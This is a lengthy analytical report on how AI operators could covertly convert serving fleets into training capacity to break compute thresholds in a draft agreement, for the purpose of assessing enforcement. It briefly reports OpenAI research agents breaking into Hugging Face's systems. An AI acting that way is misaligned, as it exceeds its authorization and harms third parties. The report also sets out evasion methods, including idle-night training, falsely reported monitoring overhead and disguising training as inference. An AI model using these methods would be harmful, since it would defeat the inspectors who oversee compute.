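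Meta installed liquid-cooled GB200s in a conventional air-cooled data center without the pipes, pumps and heat exchangers of a building-wide liquid loop. Beside each rack of GB200s, the company placed two cooling racks, which circulate liquid through the chips and release the heat into the air of the hall. The cooling racks add only about 3% to the power of the servers, but they spread the heat over more floor. If each of them needs as much floor as a computing rack, the heat comes to about 17 kW per rack position, almost the same as for the air-cooled H100s.

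That method matters mainly for bringing new chips into an old hall. A violator who converts a serving fleet leaves the chips in place, in racks that already have the right type of cooling. But the building may not be able to remove the heat from all the racks running at full load for weeks.

A tank of chilled water can absorb the extra heat from a short peak in serving. A thousand cubic meters of water, allowed to warm by 10°C, would absorb an extra 20 MW for about 35 minutes. Training would produce the extra heat continuously, so the tank would stay warm and the chillers' steady capacity would limit how much heat the hall could remove.

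If the chillers could remove only 80% of the heat produced at full load, the operator would have to cut power to match. By the same method as in the power example, the best mix of power caps and idle chips would slow training by about 16%. The effects of power and cooling shortages should not be added together, because a cap that solves the larger shortage also solves the smaller.

Hot weather can also leave less power for the computers. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling at Meta's site sometimes needed more power in summer than the planners had expected. Each main switchboard has 300 kW reserved for cooling. If a heat wave pushed that to 400 kW, the computers would lose 100 of their 2,700 kW, or about 4%. A violator could avoid this loss by training in winter.

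The time needed to add cooling to a working hall is uncertain, and Ardestani and colleagues don't report how long Meta's cooling racks took to install. The 18 to 36 months for building a whole data center is a reasonable upper limit for installing a full liquid loop. Racks like Meta's, which have their own loop, should be much faster to install if the hall has the floor space and the supplier has stock. For a run of a few months, a violator would usually do better to accept the cap and start than to wait for more cooling.

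### Giving up the backup

Customers expect a service to survive a power failure, so operators keep some capacity in reserve. Training can do without much of this reserve, because a run can restart from its last saved copy. If a run saves a copy every 30 minutes, it loses an average of 15 minutes of work in a power failure, plus the time to restart.

Suppose the 100 MW hall has four power feeds that can each carry about 33 MW. The operator loads each to only 25 MW so that the other three can supply the hall if one fails. A violator could load all four fully and get about 133 MW, enough to run all 130 MW of equipment without any caps. This works only if the feeds are the limit, rather than the grid connection, the upstream transformers or the chillers.

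Using the reserved power makes the site more fragile. If one feed failed, the other three would be a third over their limit and could trip in well under a minute. Software that reacts within about ten seconds, as Dimmer appears to, could reduce the load in time, or the operator could let part of the hall lose power and restart the run on the rest. Some serving halls have less reserve to release because their operators already use it. Flex, a 2021 system that Ardestani and colleagues cite, was designed to let data centers operate with no reserved power.

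Being able to stop can also help a site get more power from the grid. Song and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the US power system could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut back briefly when demand was highest. A utility with spare capacity for most of the year might let a site draw more on those terms. Because the utility would have to agree first, this is more useful to a state than to a firm acting in secret.

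### How much a run would slow down

Power and cooling could stop a training run outright in a few cases. Breakers would trip if the operator started a run in an oversubscribed hall without power caps, though the operator can avoid this by changing settings. A utility or government could also cut off the site's power, depending on who controls the grid.

Otherwise the run is only slower. In a hall that its operator planned for pre-training, smoothing the power swings might be the only source of delay, adding a day or two to a 33-day run. A pessimistic case is a GB200 site with 30% more equipment than it can power, where uneven switchboards waste another 10% and filler work takes 5%. Training would then run at about 69% of full speed, and the 33-day run would take 48 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's threshold for a ban, would take about 12 hours instead of 8.

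A poor network or poor software could slow the run more than that, since a fall in utilization from 35% to 15% would more than double its length even with unlimited power.

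## Experiments with training that needs little conversion

Two kinds of training avoid much of the cost of a slow network: low-communication training and reinforcement learning.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method whose name is short for distributed low-communication training. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, whereas DiLoCo works in rounds:

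1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights, $\theta$.
2. Each group trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the text, using an ordinary optimizer. Group $m$ ends the round with weights $\theta_m$.
3. The groups work out how far their weights have moved and average the changes of all $M$ groups.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average change to $\theta$. Every group receives the result and starts the next round from it.

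In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m), \qquad v \leftarrow \mu v + \Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\Delta + \mu v)$$

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Plain averaging would lower the weight by 0.08, to 0.92. The outer optimizer also keeps a running total $v$ of earlier changes, called momentum, which moves the weight further when successive rounds change it in the same direction. The setting $\eta$ controls the size of each change, and $\mu$ controls how long the momentum lasts.

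Because the groups communicate only once per round, traffic falls by a factor of $H$, but the groups may drift apart between rounds. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two groups walk down parallel valleys, the average of their positions may lie on the hill between the valleys.

The first experiments used eight groups, 500 steps per round and models with 60 to 400 million weights. A model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity (lower when a model predicts text better) of 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with ordinary training on the same amount of data and computation. Running ordinary training for eight times as many steps gave 14.72, but took eight times as long. Lengthening rounds from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But these models were thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and most runs started from a model that had already received some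 ordinary training.

### From small models to 72 billion weights

The original method sends all its data at the end of each round, so the links still need a high peak capacity. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the exchange out by sending a few layers at a time. The groups also keep training while the data travel, and they round each number to four bits before sending it.

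In one test of streaming training, two groups of chips trained a model with one billion weights on 250 billion tokens. The groups exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 in ordinary training, and the final loss was the same. Exchanging data only every 100 steps cut the total by a factor of 100, and sending shorter numbers cut it by another factor of four. On a link of one gigabit a second, ordinary training would take an estimated 1,097 hours and the streaming version 8.75. With unlimited bandwidth, both would take 6.75 hours.

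The method needs extra memory for the shared weights and the momentum. If the chips held all of it, the weights and optimizer data would take up two-thirds more space. But a group's chips have to hold only the few layers being exchanged, and the rest can stay in ordinary server memory. For a model with 100 billion weights, the extra memory on the chips is an estimated 2%.

Larger models seem to tolerate DiLoCo better. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary training at several model sizes. With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.1% higher at 90 million weights but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Even a gap of 1.1% takes a lot of computation to close. Judging by how quickly the loss fell with size in the ordinary runs, the smaller model would need about 80% more computation to match ordinary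 training, and the larger one about 25% more. With two groups, DiLoCo slightly beat ordinary training at 2.4 billion weights, and it also did better in test runs at 4 and 10 billion.

In all these versions, a group that stalls can hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each group train at its own speed. A separate program, running on ordinary processors, collects part of the model from whichever groups are ready and waits briefly for late ones if there is time. It gives more influence to groups that have processed more text. In the paper's tests on models of up to nine billion weights, quality was similar to that of ordinary training. A model with five billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with the new method and 70.1 with ordinary training.

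Two of their other tests resembled conditions in a serving fleet. In one, groups with different generations of Google's TPU trained a single model without an overall loss of quality. In the other, four groups trained throughout and up to twelve more joined from time to time, to imitate chips that are free at night. With all twelve, the run took 62% of its normal time, compared with 80% when ordinary training used the same extra chips.

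The 62% is probably optimistic. It is the figure you get if half the work runs at normal speed, the other half runs four times as fast, and joining takes no time. An operator would also have to load the training software each evening and return the chips to serving each morning.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. A single H100 in a training cluster typically has a network port about a hundred times as fast. Douillard says the system can use spare computing capacity wherever it is, which for a cloud company would include idle serving chips.

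*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public run of this kind. Participants connected over the internet trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and a scoring system rejected poor or dishonest contributions.

Their method compresses the data much more than Streaming DiLoCo does. From every block of 4,096 changes, a participant sends only the 64 largest, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. The participant adds the changes it didn't send to those of the next round, so they aren't lost.

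Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time computing. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet by the company Prime Intellect, the figure was 82% with a model of 10 billion weights.

The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues give for Covenant don't quite fit these times. Each participant has to download 19 compressed updates of about two gigabytes each. Doing that in 70 seconds takes over 4 gigabits a second, but they give a limit of 500 megabits a second per node. The limit may apply to each GPU, which would roughly resolve the difference. If it applies to the whole machine, downloading would take ten minutes and the GPUs would compute for only about two-thirds of the time. The method would still work, but its efficiency would be much lower than the published figure.

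Covenant scored 67.1% on MMLU, an exam-style test, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. On HellaSwag, which tests how well a model completes everyday descriptions, Covenant scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text, but released it in 2023, and the two models learned from different data. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of slow links.

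| Method | Largest model | Groups | Reduction in traffic | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.4 billion weights | Usually 8 | 500 times | Slightly better at equal computation |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion with all three changes | 2 | 400 times | Same loss |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion in direct comparisons | 8 | About 100 times | Similar benchmark scores |
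| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 146 times from compression, and one exchange every 30 steps | No controlled comparison |

Covenant used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the amount at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run and about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The experiments make a low-communication run just above the draft threshold look practical, but they are much weaker evidence that a frontier run would be.

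### Why the number of groups matters

Low-communication training reduces traffic between groups of GPUs, but each group must still hold a full copy of the training state and exchange gradients among its own GPUs at every step. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples, that takes at least 200 H100s on a fast network. A site with slow links between its eight-GPU servers couldn't train a model of that size just by switching to DiLoCo.

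Newer racks make this easier. One rack of 72 GB200s can hold the training state of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model, so an operator could treat each rack as a group and hardly use the network between racks. But a site with 39,500 GB200s would have about 550 such groups. Douillard, Feng and colleagues tried up to 64 groups with a very small model, and the later experiments used 20 or fewer.

Rahman simulated how much efficiency training would lose if small groups of chips were connected by consumer-grade internet links. Efficiency here means the share of the computation that is as useful as it would be in a single cluster. It is about 80% for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and falls to about 15% at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B. At 10²⁵ FLOP, slow links make the run cost about three times as much as it would in one cluster. Most of the loss in the larger runs comes from averaging model copies that have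 diverged across many groups.

Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 groups. The simulation extrapolates them to larger runs, by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of groups. Rahman considers most of these extrapolations pessimistic, but also makes some assumptions that favor the violator, such as an unlimited supply of fresh text, so the low figure of 15% could be too high or too low. Rahman also doubts that monitoring internet traffic would expose such a run, and considers chip registration more useful.

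### Joining large sites

A cloud company can combine a few large sites instead of relying on hundreds of small groups. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier examples takes 33 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Eight such sites would take just over five days at 80% efficiency. At 15% efficiency they would take 28 days, only slightly less than one site alone.

The higher figure seems more realistic for eight sites. The results of Charles and colleagues imply an efficiency of about 80% for eight groups training a model with 2.4 billion weights, and the efficiency loss shrank as models grew. No public experiment has tested whether that trend continues to frontier scale.

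Conventional network links between sites could be enough. For the 671-billion-weight model, with 10-second steps and one combined exchange per site, ordinary training would need about 2.1 terabits a second in each direction at every site. With Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit numbers and an exchange every 100 steps, the average falls to about 5 gigabits a second, close to what Google DeepMind used between its four regions.

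Dedicated fiber could carry even the higher figure. Rahman summarizes a 2025 study for Epoch AI in which Sevilla and Troynikov concluded that it was technically feasible for frontier-scale data centers to work together on one run, and that this would let developers get around limits on the power available at any one place. Their example joins 23 large sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber and draws 10 gigawatts in total.

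Converted cloud regions would suit that design much better than scattered small servers. The sites average about 435 megawatts, so each would have room for a large cluster with a fast internal network. By Epoch AI's figures for GB200s, 10 gigawatts of IT power would run about 12 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025, so probably only a state that could command several companies' fleets would attempt it. A smaller version, using three or four sites that one company already connects by fiber, would need much less coordination.

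### Reinforcement learning on serving hardware

Reinforcement learning needs even less conversion. The model usually attempts each task several times, and these attempts, called rollouts, use the same software and cache as its answers to customers. The chips that generate rollouts don't have to compute gradients or store optimizer data.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that rollouts make up most of the computation in reinforcement learning, but the share depends on how one measures it. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while learning from it takes six. If the trainer uses every attempt once, rollouts account for only 25% of the operations. But chips generate text at low utilization, since they spend much of their time waiting for memory. The share of chip time is

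$$\frac{2/u_g}{2/u_g + 6k/u_t}$$

where $u_g$ and $u_t$ are the utilization in generation and in weight updates, and $k$ is the share of attempts that the trainer uses. Trainers often discard some. If a model solves a task on every attempt, for example, comparing the attempts reveals nothing about which approach is better. The table assumes, for illustration, 10% utilization in generation and 35% in updates.

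| Attempts used for updates | Rollouts' share of operations | Rollouts' share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 54% |
| Half | 40% | 70% |
| A quarter | 57% | 82% |

A trainer can also use the same attempts for several updates, which would lower these shares. Long attempts raise them because the caches fill the memory and leave room for fewer attempts at once. The share of operations matters for an agreement that counts FLOP, but the share of chip time matters more for conversion because it shows how much of the fleet can keep doing its existing work.

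If rollouts take 80% of the chip time on a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, only 20,000 chips would have to switch to training. At 35% utilization, those chips would exceed the draft agreement's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about four hours, even if the limit counted only the weight updates.

The rollout chips can also be far from the training chips. Sending a remote site one 8-bit copy of the 671-billion-weight model every half hour takes 3 gigabits a second, and the site can then pass the copy along its own network. The return traffic is mostly text, and 10,000 GPUs each writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce only 0.16 gigabits a second. The trainer may have changed the weights by the time the attempts arrive, but reinforcement learning can still work with a small lag.

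Prime Intellect used this arrangement in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors' GPUs around the world generated the rollouts, and a central group of machines updated the weights and sent out new copies. The run started from an open model that was already good at reasoning, so it shows that distant, mixed hardware can generate rollouts, but not that such hardware can produce a strong model from scratch. Rahman expects reinforcement learning to be easier to distribute than pre-training.

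A company that serves a frontier model could do the same within its own fleet, using capacity that customers don't need at night. Covert diversion would then take much less capacity from the service than a separate pre-training run of similar length.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Serving can also produce the text for a later training run. Developers have models write synthetic data, such as practice problems, explanations and worked solutions. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one.

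Ten thousand GPUs, each generating 1,000 tokens a second, would produce a trillion tokens in 28 hours. If the model generating them uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, that takes about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training a student model with 10 billion weights on the same text takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. A rule that counted only the training would therefore leave out more than half of the computation used to produce the student.

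The amount of text is a poor guide to its value, though. A trillion tokens of repetitive answers might teach the student little, and a student trained only to imitate usually doesn't surpass its teacher by much. Synthetic data pose a greater problem for an agreement when developers can check the text, for example by running programs or verifying proofs, because they can then keep only text that is better than the model's usual output.

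### Where the line between training and inference fails

A rule that bans training and permits inference would not cover some of the ways models now gain ability. Generating rollouts and synthetic data is computationally inference, but its purpose is training. Developers can also improve results by giving a model more computation for each answer, without changing its weights. Rahman cites work suggesting that this can, within limits, substitute for a larger training run.

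Current laws wouldn't settle these cases. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. Regulators have no independent technical way to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across several reporting boundaries.

One reply is that all these methods still depend on a strong base model. Rollouts from a weak model contain few successes to learn from, and a distilled model needs a capable teacher. Limits on pre-training would therefore still restrain a newcomer. They would restrain companies that already serve frontier models when an agreement begins less, because those companies have the base model and the fleet. It is uncertain how far reinforcement learning could improve a fixed base model, and this matters more for these companies than the speed of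 their networks.

Another reply is that somebody still has to update the weights. In the example above, this takes 20,000 chips with a training network, a much smaller target for inspectors than the whole fleet but still a large installation. An agreement could require developers to declare every weight update and count the rollouts used for it. This would work less well if low-communication training let a developer split the updates among several sites, although each site would still need enough memory and fast enough links to train a full copy of the model.

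## Operating records and the time a changeover takes

Reinforcement learning and low-communication training reduce how much capacity a violator needs to convert, but some chips still have to switch from serving to training. There seems to be no public record of an operator converting a whole serving fleet for one large run. Several operators have moved chips between serving and training for commercial reasons, and their records include times for parts of the changeover.

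### DeepSeek's nightly switch

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of V3 and R1, moves servers between serving customers and training models every day. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025), a translation of the company's own account, describes how this follows demand. Every node (a server with eight H800 GPUs) serves customers during the day, when demand is high, and DeepSeek reassigns some nodes to research and training at night, when demand is low.

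Over 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, the service used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. The average is 82% of the peak, so about 18% of the fleet's time was free for other work. The traffic figures support this. The service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. At the speeds DeepSeek reports, 73,700 tokens a second for reading and 14,800 for writing, that would keep 227 nodes busy all day. (The translation gives these speeds per H800, but the totals only fit if they are per node.)

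DeepSeek doesn't report how long the switch takes. It must be fairly short, since switching for several hours in each direction would take up the night. The company's chips use the same number formats for serving as for training, which helps. DeepSeek's *open infra index* also lists a single file system that handles training data, saved copies of a model and the serving cache.

The free capacity averaged 51 nodes, or 410 GPUs. At 35% utilization, these would take nearly three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating the pre-training of V3, which used 14.8 trillion tokens according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, would take about nine months. DeepSeek doesn't say what the nodes do at night. They may run many small experiments, which are much easier to stop and start than one job that fills a site.

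### Stopping and restarting at OpenAI

OpenAI's records are less direct evidence of conversion, because its shift from research toward serving in 2025 could have happened without any. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, so OpenAI could have made the shift by assigning new chips to customers.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped much of its research work at short notice after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately paused the generation of model output in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused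 reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, while work on customer products continued. OpenAI could therefore halt much of its research computing without shutting down its service.

Restarting took longer. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. Most of this delay came from new safety and security requirements, which a violator could ignore, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast engineers could restart a run if nothing else held them back. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used the idle chips to serve customers in the meantime.

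### Handing over a whole site

SpaceX has moved far more chips than DeepSeek, but it moved them from training to serving. In February 2025, the company reported jobs using more than 150,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get all of the site's capacity, over 220,000 GPUs, "within the month" and use it to improve service for subscribers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) assumes that Anthropic started using the site on 1 June.

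If so, a very large site changed both its user and its main job in less than four weeks. An internal conversion could be faster because it doesn't involve installing another company's software and security systems. But serving can use a network built for training, whereas a conversion from serving to training may start with a network that is too slow.

The Google rental had a slower schedule. The companies signed it by 5 June 2026, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the chips. According to the filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026), capacity was to rise through September at a reduced fee, and SpaceX had a one-month grace period. The schedule allowed nearly four months for about 110,000 GPUs, half as many as at Colossus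 1. However, SpaceX may have had to install some of the chips first, and a contract deadline shows only how much time the supplier wanted.

The time xAI took to build Colossus 1 is a loose upper limit on the time a conversion takes, because a violator with a working serving hall already has the building, power, cooling and chips. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that xAI brought the first cluster online in 122 days by converting an old factory. Epoch AI dates the first visible work to 24 April 2024 and estimates that the site had 25,000 H100s on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September.

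SpaceX later had trouble using the same site for training. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, SpaceX planned to train its Grok models on Colossus 1 together with two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Delays on the links and an aging network hindered this plan. The mix of chip generations added to the problem because the newer chips had to wait for the older ones. SpaceX decided the site was worth more as a rental.

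SpaceX had this problem despite having experienced engineers and chips bought for training, so anyone trying to combine serving sites quickly could have it too. But the problem seems to have affected ordinary training, in which all the chips stay synchronized. Google DeepMind's low-communication run covered much greater distances, although its model had only 12 billion weights.

### From the order to the finished model

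The table puts these records into a timeline for the example site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes the power and network are already good enough, since earlier sections cover refit times.

| Stage | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drain traffic | 10 minutes to 1 day | Speed of DeepSeek's answers and its nightly switch |
| Reassign machines | Up to 1 day within a company, 1 to 4 weeks between companies | DeepSeek and Colossus 1 |
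| Test links | 1 to 7 days | Assumption |
| Move data | 1 hour to 1 day | Calculation |
| Adapt software | Nothing to several months | Depends on what the operator already runs |
| Ramp up | 1 to 7 days | Assumption |
| Train | 8 hours for 10²⁴ FLOP, 33 days for 10²⁶ | Calculation at 35% utilization |
| Post-train | 6 to 23 days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Calculation at 5 to 20% utilization |

To drain traffic from a server, an operator would stop sending it new requests and wait for the current ones to finish. This is quick because most requests are short. DeepSeek's service generated 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, so a 10,000-token answer took about eight minutes. Agents that work on a task for hours would need longer, and customers would lose their work if the operator didn't wait.

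Moving the data isn't much of an obstacle either, at least for text. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up 59 terabytes at four bytes per token. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry that in 80 minutes, and a 10-gigabit link in 13 hours. A large collection of video would take much longer.

The software stage varies most in length. A developer that already trains on the same kind of chip can reuse its programs. If the company has used the fleet's chips only for serving, engineers may need months to get an efficient backward pass working. They could do this before the order comes, on a small test cluster that would hardly affect the service.

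How long testing and ramp-up take depends on how many parts are faulty. A serving fleet may contain slow cables and unreliable chips that nobody needed to replace but that would slow a training job. Engineers usually start a job on part of a cluster, remove faulty components, and then add machines. This is harder with a bigger cluster. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If those were GB200s, the cluster was over two and a half times the size of the example site.

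Failures continue during the run. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the time. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 H100s would stop every half hour. If the operator saved a copy every five minutes and needed five more to restart, the job would lose an average of 7.5 minutes per failure, and the 33-day run would take 45 days. If the operator saved every two minutes and restarted in two, it would take 37 days. Chips that have served customers for a year may fail less often than new ones, because many defective parts break early.

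The range for post-training uses the utilization that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning in their main text. Their appendix uses 1 to 10% instead, which would lengthen the time for the same 10²⁵ FLOP to between 12 days and nearly four months. Reinforcement learning could therefore take longer than pre-training even with a tenth of the operations.

### Three kinds of operator

The next table adds up the stages for three kinds of operator. It assumes each operator has the software ready, and it leaves out post-training and failures.

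| Operator | Changeover | Breakout time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Breakout time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a mixed fleet | 2 to 17 days | 2 to 17 days | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Cloud that evicts its tenants | 9 days to 6 weeks | 9 days to 6 weeks | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Cloud that gives 90 days' notice | 13 to 15 weeks | 13 to 15 weeks | 18 to 20 weeks |
| Small sites without a fast network | 2 to 8 weeks | 4 to 10 weeks | Years |

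A developer that trains and serves on the same chips has the shortest changeover. It can start with clusters it used for research before the ban, where the network has already carried large jobs. The changeover time is more likely to be at the upper end of the range if the developer's chips span several generations, as at Colossus 1.

For a cloud company, the tenants are the main source of delay. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* reports that Musk described SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and added that "we might need it back at some point". The companies later changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings and finds two agreements. Under one, SpaceX could give notice in January 2027 at the earliest and get the chips back in early April.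 Under the other, it could give notice in March and get them back at the end of May. If SpaceX decided in December 2026 to train on the chips and kept to the contracts, it would have to wait four to six months.

A cloud company that ignores its contracts can cut tenants off in minutes, but it would probably lose many other customers. It may also have to find every tenant's jobs and protect or delete their data. The slow end of the range, four weeks, matches the Colossus 1 handover, although that site had only one user to move out.

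Small sites are limited by how many chips can work together. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory to train a model with 30 billion weights, which would take 10²⁴ FLOP on 5.6 trillion tokens. But no public experiment with large models has used more than about 20 groups of chips, and 20 servers, each acting as one group, would need seven months. If each of 20 sites first wired 16 servers into a group, the 2,560 GPUs would finish in about 16 days at the 80% efficiency that Rahman estimates for a run of this size. The changeover range in the table mostly allows time for the network parts to be delivered and the software to be tested. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same GPUs would take more than three and a half years.

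Small sites could produce rollouts much sooner, since they already run the right software, but another site would have to do the weight updates.

### How much capacity could go missing

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how much capacity an operator could divert covertly. The service used every node at its daytime peak, so DeepSeek had spare capacity only when demand was lower.

Suppose the example site has the same average and peak, with the whole fleet in use for 16 hours a day and a constant lower level of use for the other eight. The lower level would be 45% of the fleet, leaving 55% free every night. Averaged over the day, this is equivalent to having 18% of the chips free all the time. The real curve will be smoother, but the run time depends on the average.

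An operator couldn't use all of this capacity. If it kept a tenth of the fleet in reserve for unexpected demand and lost an hour a night to switching, it could train on 45% of the chips for seven hours, which is 13% of the site's capacity.

| Training run | Whole site | All idle time (18%) | With reserve and switching (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 48 minutes | First night | First night |
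| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 hours | Second night | Third night |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 days | 6 months | 8 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.5 months | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

A violator could therefore break both of the draft agreement's limits within days using only idle time at one large site. Training a frontier model this way would require many such sites or a long time. With half of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the 10²⁶ run would take about a month on 13% of that capacity.

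These figures come from a single day at one company. A service with customers on every continent has flatter demand because some of them are always awake. Low night prices also raise demand during quiet hours. DeepSeek offered night discounts, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Ending the discounts would free more chips, but customers would see the price rise. If average demand were 90% of the peak, only 10% of capacity would be free, before subtracting what is lost to reserve and switching, and the 10²⁶ run would take at least 11 months.

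A violator could also hide capacity by reporting a legitimate use for it. OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as generating the output it monitors. If a firm reported that overhead for its whole service but did no monitoring, it would free one-sixth of its serving chips around the clock. An inspector would have to check what the monitoring software does.

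### What customers, staff and investors would notice

Taking chips from the service during the day would soon affect customers. Anthropic was short of capacity in early 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that this led to aggressive usage caps and a move to usage-based pricing. When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paid plans and removed the lower peak-hour limits for two of those plans. Colossus 1's 276,000 H100-equivalents amounted to less than a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. A developer that secretly removed a similar share of its chips would probably have to bring such limits back.

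Customers couldn't tell why their limits had tightened, though. Shortages are common when demand grows this fast, and a company could blame a popular new product or a late delivery. Tighter limits would be more suspicious if the company had just received a large number of chips.

More people inside the company would know. Someone has to reserve the machines, prepare the data and respond when the job fails, which could happen every half hour on a large cluster. OpenAI's one-by-one review of its research jobs suggests how many people normally know what is running. Details like this do become public, as Bloomberg's account of SpaceX's network problems shows. A state could reduce the risk by using a small team with security clearances, but that team would have more trouble finding faults across 100,000 chips.

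Investors would notice if a cloud provider evicted a major tenant. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting computing power. The loss of such a tenant would show up in the next quarterly results, if the tenant hadn't already announced it, but a 33-day run could be over before those results came out. Using idle chips at night might not affect revenue, and the main financial trace would be a higher electricity bill.

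### Starting from an existing model

All these times are shorter if the violator already has a strong model and can go straight to reinforcement learning. A developer with a mixed fleet would finish in about one to six weeks, assuming a changeover of 2 to 17 days and 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training at the utilization in the timeline. It would need six to ten weeks if it first had to pre-train a base model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

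The gain depends on how much further training can improve the existing model. A developer that has already done a lot of reinforcement learning may get little from a few more weeks of it and need a larger base model. The shortcut is most useful when an agreement stops a developer soon after it finishes pre-training.

A firm without a strong model can train on the outputs of someone else's. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Training on this many exchanges can replace some post-training work, but the firm still needs a base model, which it could download if a good enough open one exists.

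Better algorithms also shorten the training run. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and is close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use. The table applies this range to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP when an agreement begins.

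| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 19 days | 10 days | 6 days |
| 3 times | 11 days | 4 days | 30 hours |
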